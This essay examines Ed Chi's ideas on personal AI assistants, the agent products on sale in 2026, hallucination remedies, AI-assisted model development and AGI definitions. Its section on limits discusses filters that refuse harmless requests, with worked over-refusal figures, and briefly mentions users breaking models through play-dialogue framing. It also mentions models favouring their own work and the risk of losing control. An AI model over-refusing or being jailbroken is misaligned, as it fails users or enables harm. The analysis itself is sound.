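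The remedy can fail because the Talker relies on the same possibly outdated record to determine whether it should wait. In the example, the record changed to the planning phase only after the user had received the hasty plan and asked for something better. Waiting didn't ensure good advice either. The record listed noise and light as the main problem, but the Reasoner's plan began with wall colours and paint videos, and later it suggested "healing frequencies". The published results consist of sample conversations, with no measurements of response time or sleep. They make the division of labour plausible but don't show that it produces a good coach.

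### One more episode

Chi's proposal faces a harder test when what a person wants now conflicts with what they want in the long run. Suppose a user told the assistant in January that she wanted to be asleep by midnight, and one night at half past twelve she asks for the next episode of a series.

A recommender that maximizes the chance of viewing plays it. So does a fast Talker whose record lacks the goal. Even Chi's idea of reflecting the viewer's current state points the same way if taken literally, because her current state is that she wants to watch. A slower system could weigh both wishes. Say that the episode is worth 8 points to her tonight and costs her goal 6 points, that stopping is worth 0, and that w is the weight on tonight. The system plays the episode if

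8w − 6(1 − w) > 0,

which means if w is more than about 0.43. Everything depends on w, and viewing data can't reveal it, because the data include all the late nights that she regretted.

The companion paper's call to reflect users' values supports giving the goal some weight, but it doesn't settle who decides how much. Iason Gabriel, a researcher on Google DeepMind's ethics team, addresses the relationship between user and assistant more directly in Google Workspace's *Thinking through the ethics of AI assistants with Iason Gabriel* (2025). He describes an assistant that does what its user says "within reason" and imagines one that coaches people and protects them from distractions. He also wants relationships with assistants to support long-term health without undermining the user's autonomy, two aims that conflict at half past twelve.

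A reasonable assistant would mention the bedtime once and then play the episode if she still wanted it. If she had asked in January for a firm refusal, it could refuse, as long as she could cancel the arrangement the next day. It would also have to notice when a goal had lapsed. By Christakopoulou's figures, nearly half of people's interests last less than a year, and goals may not last any longer, so by June it might be better to ask whether she still cares about the midnight bedtime. All of this requires an accurate memory, slow reasoning that starts when it should, and user alignment.

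### Objections to such an assistant

Privacy is the most obvious objection. An assistant that can tell you where you left your glasses has recorded the room and anyone else in it. According to ChatTube's summary, Chi listed privacy among the challenges at KDD, along with personalization and over-memorization, in which a model stores pieces of its training data and may repeat them. Gabriel expects people to tell assistants things they would never have told a computer, and says developers must build safeguards for those conversations. Neither man explains how to protect a bystander who never agreed to be recorded.

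Good evidence supports the objection that developers mistake engagement for benefit, and some of it comes from the companion research itself. When Google tested a feed organized by journeys on live users, Christakopoulou reported 2.63% more engaged users, 0.04% more engagement, 0.05% less abandonment and 0.15% more diverse recommendations. These differences were statistically significant, but they don't show whether users learned a skill, such as playing the ukulele. The companion paper had called for evaluation that reflects users' values. Developers tend to default to engagement because they can measure a click in a second, while a new skill takes months to learn.

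Manipulation becomes a bigger risk when software can both persuade users and buy things for them. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, expects the company's new personal agent, Muse, to earn more per user than its apps do, according to *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse* (Bell, 2026). *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta has promised to keep conversations with Muse away from advertising. That promise is useful, but an agent that books hotels could still favour a partner's hotel without showing an advertisement. Chi's 2025 abstract doesn't discuss this conflict of interest, though the biography beneath it lists improvements to Google's advertising among his achievements.

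Gabriel is fairly optimistic about users' dependence on AI. He cites evidence that people who use AI companions feel better and get on better with others, partly because they can rehearse conversations. Much of this evidence is self-reported, and people who dislike such companions presumably stop using them. Gabriel also suggests check-ins in which the assistant pushes back, and says that an AI should not pretend to be human. The second rule is easy to apply, but check-ins are harder because they may reduce use, which gives a company that measures success by use a reason to make them rare. Applying the principle of "long-term health" also requires deciding how to measure it.

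### The agents on sale in late 2026

Google, Meta and OpenAI now all offer something close to a personal assistant. Google announced one on 19 May 2026 (AP, *Google announces slew of AI advances*, 2026). By July it was widening access to Gemini Spark, which takes on longer tasks for subscribers. The rollout excluded the European Economic Area, the UK, Switzerland and Nigeria (Sharma, *More people can now try Gemini Spark as Google broadens access*, 2026). By August, Spark had reached 160 countries, and it can carry out a chain of tasks with the user's own accounts and passwords (Belfiore, *Gemini Spark*, 2026).

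Meta launched Muse on 8 September for adults in the United States. People message it in its own app or in WhatsApp. Ortutay (2026), in *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*, reports that it can book travel, fill in forms, negotiate and draw up a year's exercise plan. It runs on a virtual machine (a walled-off computer in software), which also holds the user's data. The virtual machine should help keep other people out, but it can't stop Muse from sending the wrong email. According to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026), more than 10 million people in the US and Canada set up accounts in about the first six weeks, though this is a much weaker sign of success than weekly use.

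OpenAI's agents, called Dots, come closest to the proactive assistant Chi described in his keynote. They reached subscribers paying $20 a month on 2 December, after about two months on the $100 plan. In one example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot finds that a television the user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper, checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. In Chi's terms, the purchase is information about the user, the new price is the context, and the item is an action, the refund request.

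These products resemble Google's corporate vision more than Chi's abstract. They mostly handle errands through email, calendars and web browsers, while Chi wrote about discovery and learning, and his demonstrations relied on a camera. They also still need supervision. Begeek's *Gemini Spark* (2026) warns that people must watch Spark to prevent errors, which uses up some of the time it saves. OpenAI's approval step before the refund is a sensible precaution against such errors.

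Cost is another weakness. OpenAI's head of consumer products called Dots "compute-heavy", and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, describes how the company made them cheap enough for the $20 plan. It now sends some tasks to models that need less computing power than GPT-6 Astra, its top model when Dots launched. OpenAI says the newer GPT-6.2 Sol costs about a seventh as much as GPT-6 Astra on harder everyday tasks, as measured by LifeVal, its own test of jobs such as ordering groceries and booking classes. Matching computation to the task is also the practical point of Chi's third trend, but OpenAI switches between models, whereas Chi wrote of a single assistant with both kinds of thinking.

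## The limits Chi names and what Chi expects of AI

An assistant is only useful for errands and plans if people can rely on it, and Chi has been fairly open about why they often can't. At the Taipei press session in 2023, according to *Google Bard 官方大解密*, he listed five difficulties in developing generative AI:

- A model's answers may be wrong, especially on complex or factual subjects. When Google first advertised Bard in February 2023, the chatbot credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system. The Very Large Telescope in Chile had taken one in 2004. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about 8% of its share price.
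- Its answers may reflect prejudices or one-sided views in the training data. A model that has read mostly about male surgeons may write "he" for a surgeon whose sex nobody has mentioned.
- It may seem to have opinions or feelings. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, argued publicly that LaMDA was sentient.
- It may refuse a proper request, such as how to kill a frozen process on a computer, and answer one that it should refuse.
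- People will deliberately try to break it, for example by requesting instructions for a bomb as dialogue for a play.

The list closely matches one in *An overview of Bard* (2023) by Google's James Manyika, so it is the company's list at least as much as Chi's. Bard's developers said the biggest problem was yet another one, finding out what mattered most to users. *Google Gemini challenges ChatGPT*, another report on Chi's press conference, by Lin and Wu, also describes the team as eager to understand what users expected.

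Chi's remedies were uneven. On chatbots appearing to have feelings, he said the team was studying how to handle answers in the training data that sounded too personal. That conflicts a little with his 2023 abstract, where he praised chatbots for making jokes and asking questions, because a program that jokes is easier to mistake for a person. On hostile prompts, he pointed to Google's long experience with search. That experience helps, but anyone can argue with a chatbot directly, whereas people attacking a search engine mostly have to manipulate web pages.

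A looser filter refuses fewer harmless requests but lets more dangerous ones through. Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 requests are dangerous, and that a filter stops 95% of those but also 2% of the harmless ones. It lets 5 dangerous requests through and refuses 1,998 harmless ones, so about 95% of its refusals are mistakes. Chi's team said that it had to strike a balance, which requires deciding how bad each kind of mistake is.

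Filters also have a less obvious drawback. In Taiwan FactCheck Center's *ChatGPT恐成最大假訊息製造源?*, Ethan Tu (杜奕瑾), the founder of Taiwan AI Labs, argues that rules make a chatbot's answers more accurate, but that people find it harder to spot the wrong or biased answers that still get through. By contrast, everybody could see what was wrong with Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which Tu had earlier worked on and which the company withdrew within a day because it had picked up abusive and racist speech.

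### The challenges at the end of the KDD keynote

That same month, Chi closed his KDD keynote with a list that overlaps with the one from Taipei. According to ChatTube's machine-generated summary of the video, he covered safety, fairness, privacy, AI-generated content, over-memorization and grounding answers in sources.

Models over-memorize because the training penalty for a piece of text falls almost to zero once they can recite it. A model may therefore reproduce exactly text that appears many times in its training data, such as a stranger's phone number. Developers can remove duplicates from the data and filter the output, but they can't aim to eliminate memorization, because knowing that Paris is the capital of France is also a kind of memorization.

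Chi told the journalists in Taipei that Bard kept none of its users' personal characteristics. This privacy reassurance doesn't apply to the personalized assistant he was describing two years later, which would have to keep some.

These problems remain open. *Towards Trustworthy and Socially Responsible Generative Foundation Models*, a tutorial for the AI conference AAAI 2026, still covers privacy leaks, exclusionary bias and unintended memorization.

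### Whether search and code can stop hallucination

Chi's main remedy for hallucination was search. He said that Bard's developers had taught it to look things up properly with Google's search engine, and that it could cite what it found. A muddled sentence in the Taipei report, with no clear speaker, expresses a more ambitious hope that developers could train a model to solve problems by writing code and reasoning, which would give them a good chance of reducing hallucination further.

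Search improves grounding, which is different from truth. *Grounding and Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2024) defines an answer as grounded if every claim in it can be attributed to a document in a chosen collection. A grounded answer can therefore be false if the document is wrong, and an answer can be true without being grounded if the model learned a fact that isn't in the collection.

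In February 2025 Google's AI Overview, which puts a written answer above the search results, stated that microscopic bees power computers. *New sources of inaccuracy?*, a commentary in Harvard's *Misinformation Review*, traces the claim to an April Fool's joke that the system had cited as fact. The search had retrieved a real source, but the model failed to identify it as a joke.

Search helps only if it finds a relevant page, the page is correct, the model interprets it correctly and the answer is faithful to it. If each of these happens 95% of the time, independently of the others, all four happen only 81% of the time. AI-generated content makes correct pages harder to find, since a search may now return another model's mistake.

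A citation at least lets the reader check a claim. Xin Luna Dong, a researcher at Meta, goes further in ThinkND's *Where are We in the Journey to a Knowledgeable Assistant?* and recommends that an assistant attribute conflicting claims to their sources instead of choosing between them for the user. This is sensible for disputed questions, though it leaves the user with some of the work they wanted the assistant to do.

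Code is a stronger check on the things it can test. A program that counts the days between two dates will count them correctly, even if the model would have guessed wrong. But if the user meant working days and the model missed that, the program will run without errors and still give the wrong answer.

Checking by reasoning has the same weakness. If a model gets 10% of its answers wrong and a second look catches 80% of those errors, only 2% of answers should still be wrong. But if half the errors come from a misreading that the model repeats when it checks, all of those survive, and 6% of answers are still wrong even if the check catches 80% of the other errors. Models also tend to favour their own work when they compare it with someone else's.

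Chi's idea works best when the checker is independent of the model. For example, Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows, has checked the exponent in OpenAI's result on matrix multiplication. Few questions people ask an assistant can be stated in a form that a program like Lean can check.

OpenAI's measurements suggest that letting the model decline to answer is another remedy. In *Why language models hallucinate* (September 2025), OpenAI compared two of its models, without web search, on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. Dong defines factuality as accuracy minus hallucination, and the last column applies that definition to OpenAI's figures.

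| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | −51 |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | −4 |

The older o4-mini scores higher on accuracy alone, although it gave nearly three times as many false answers. A test that counts only right answers rewards guessing, because a guess may score a point and "I don't know" never does. Under Dong's measure, a guess that is right with probability p scores p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average, so the model should answer only if p is above one half. A higher penalty for errors would raise that threshold. The method depends on the model estimating p fairly well, and Dong says that models can do this a little but tend to be overconfident.

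Both models are old, and modern assistants can usually use search. The comparison still shows that developers could cut false answers by about two thirds without teaching a model any new facts. Search and code can then help with some of the questions the model declined.

### An early stage, and a late flight

Chi wrote in 2023 that the LLM revolution was "still in its early stages", and he repeated the point in Taipei. He was right, though the claim was a safe one to make about a technology that had reached the public less than a year earlier. Lin and Wu report that he also called Gemini, which was still in training, a cornerstone of Google's plans for language models.

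Chi expected language models to develop as speech recognition had, and to change daily life. He said that voice recognition on Android phones had been poor ten years earlier, but that phones could now recognize speech quickly even in a noisy place.

They have changed it, and they spread faster than his comparison suggested. Taiwan FactCheck Center reports that ChatGPT attracted more than 100 million users within two months of its launch. The comparison is weaker on reliability. When a phone transcribes a word incorrectly, the speaker usually sees the mistake on the screen at once. A user who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject may never notice that the answer is wrong, so users give developers much less help in finding errors.

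He also thought that speaking with a model would help people in Taiwan learn English. He was more cautious when a journalist asked whether Bard could learn Taiwanese and Hakka, which people seldom write, directly from speech. He said Google would have trouble collecting the recordings on its own and might need to work with universities. A lack of recordings limits what a model can learn, but his list of five limits doesn't include it.

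Chi's remark at KDD about passengers who complain when a flight is half an hour late was a prediction about how people would come to judge AI. Their standards have very likely risen since then. Users could forgive mistakes in Bard, which Google called an experiment, but an agent that spends their money has to get the details right. The air travel comparison shouldn't be used to dismiss every complaint about AI, though, because some are about serious failures.

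Rising standards make testing more important, and Chi seems to have agreed. *Reflections from KDD 2023* records his view that evaluating a model's outputs is critical, as it had been for recommender systems. In Taipei, Google called the people who do this its eyes and ears because they know the technology's limits best. It also said academics were welcome to lead research on testing and certification. Evaluation is harder for a chatbot than for a recommender, because judging a medical answer requires someone who knows medicine.

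### A model that helps to build its successor

The reporter credits the boldest idea from the Taipei session to Google's technical staff, so it probably wasn't Chi's. They wondered whether a language model could act as a scientist, or pretend to be one, and so continue their research and even help develop Bard. A note in brackets adds that Bard could then really grow by itself.

By November 2026 Google was doing something close to this. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who took over from Demis Hassabis as head of Google DeepMind in August, told the *Financial Times* that recursive self-improvement had helped make Gemini more capable and its releases more frequent. The term means that AI helps build a better AI, which then helps build the next one. *DeepMind主管 AI已助自身改良* (羅, 2026) gives writing code, designing experiments and analysing test results as examples. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief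 credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) adds training and debugging.

Google released four versions of Gemini in about 50 days, according to *谷歌连发“王炸”模型，逆袭背后秘诀何在？* (2026), a report by the Chinese financial news agency 财联社. Kavukcuoglu's explanation is plausible, but he has an interest in praising his laboratory's methods. Money may also explain part of the speed, since Alphabet planned to spend up to $205 billion on AI in 2026. Kavukcuoglu also said that Google would never give up human supervision completely, because it fears losing control of a system more capable than people.

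If he is right about the cause, the staff's idea of a model that helps develop its successor has come true, at least for work such as coding, testing and debugging. But 羅 and The News International both describe AI as assisting researchers. The staff's other idea, a model that acts as a scientist, demands more, because a scientist must also choose worthwhile questions and judge honestly whether a result is sound.

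Google also offers AI tools to researchers outside Google. Google Research's *A New Era of Discovery* (2026) describes a paper-review tool that has reviewed more than 10,000 papers in trials with conferences including ICML and NeurIPS. That number shows demand for automatic reviewing but doesn't measure the quality of the reviews.

### Leaving the definition to others

After Chi's lecture at NYCU, students asked him about artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. According to 魏's summary, Chi told them to focus on creating a great product and let others worry about the definition. 魏 then writes that people may one day realize they had already achieved AGI, but this thought seems to be 魏's own.

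There is a good case for Chi's advice. Engineers improved speech recognition without agreeing on what it means to understand speech, and users test a product whatever it is called. The grand terms are also too loose to plan a product around. Hassabis told the audience at Google's developer conference in May 2026 that "we're at the foothills of the singularity". The word usually means a point after which AI changes the world faster than people can follow, but he told Albergotti (2026), in *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’*, that he took it to mean "the era that we're in".

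Others at Google can't ignore the definition of AGI so easily. Kavukcuoglu calls being first to AGI the company's "north star", and Google can't know whether it has reached AGI without some idea of what AGI is. In Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026), Hassabis predicts that AGI could come within four years and says that society has only a few years to prepare. A government that took this warning seriously would also need some idea of what AGI is before it could prepare.

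A more practical objection is that safety planning needs thresholds. A developer should decide in advance which abilities would require stronger security or a delayed release. If it waits until the model is finished and competitors are close behind, it will be tempted to judge the model safe enough.

Such thresholds don't need a definition of AGI, however. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2024) sets them for particular abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or speeding up AI research. A model could cross one of these thresholds while still failing at tasks that any office worker can do, so a laboratory that waited for AGI would act too late. Chi's advice is sound for students who want to build something, and harmless in a laboratory if somebody else there sets the thresholds and can enforce them.

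In the surviving abstracts, reports and notes, Chi says nothing about when AGI might arrive, catastrophic risk, regulation or jobs. He may have discussed some of these on 8 August 2023, when he joined a KDD panel on what language models mean for universities, industry and society. *kdd2023 notes* lists the five panellists but not what they said.
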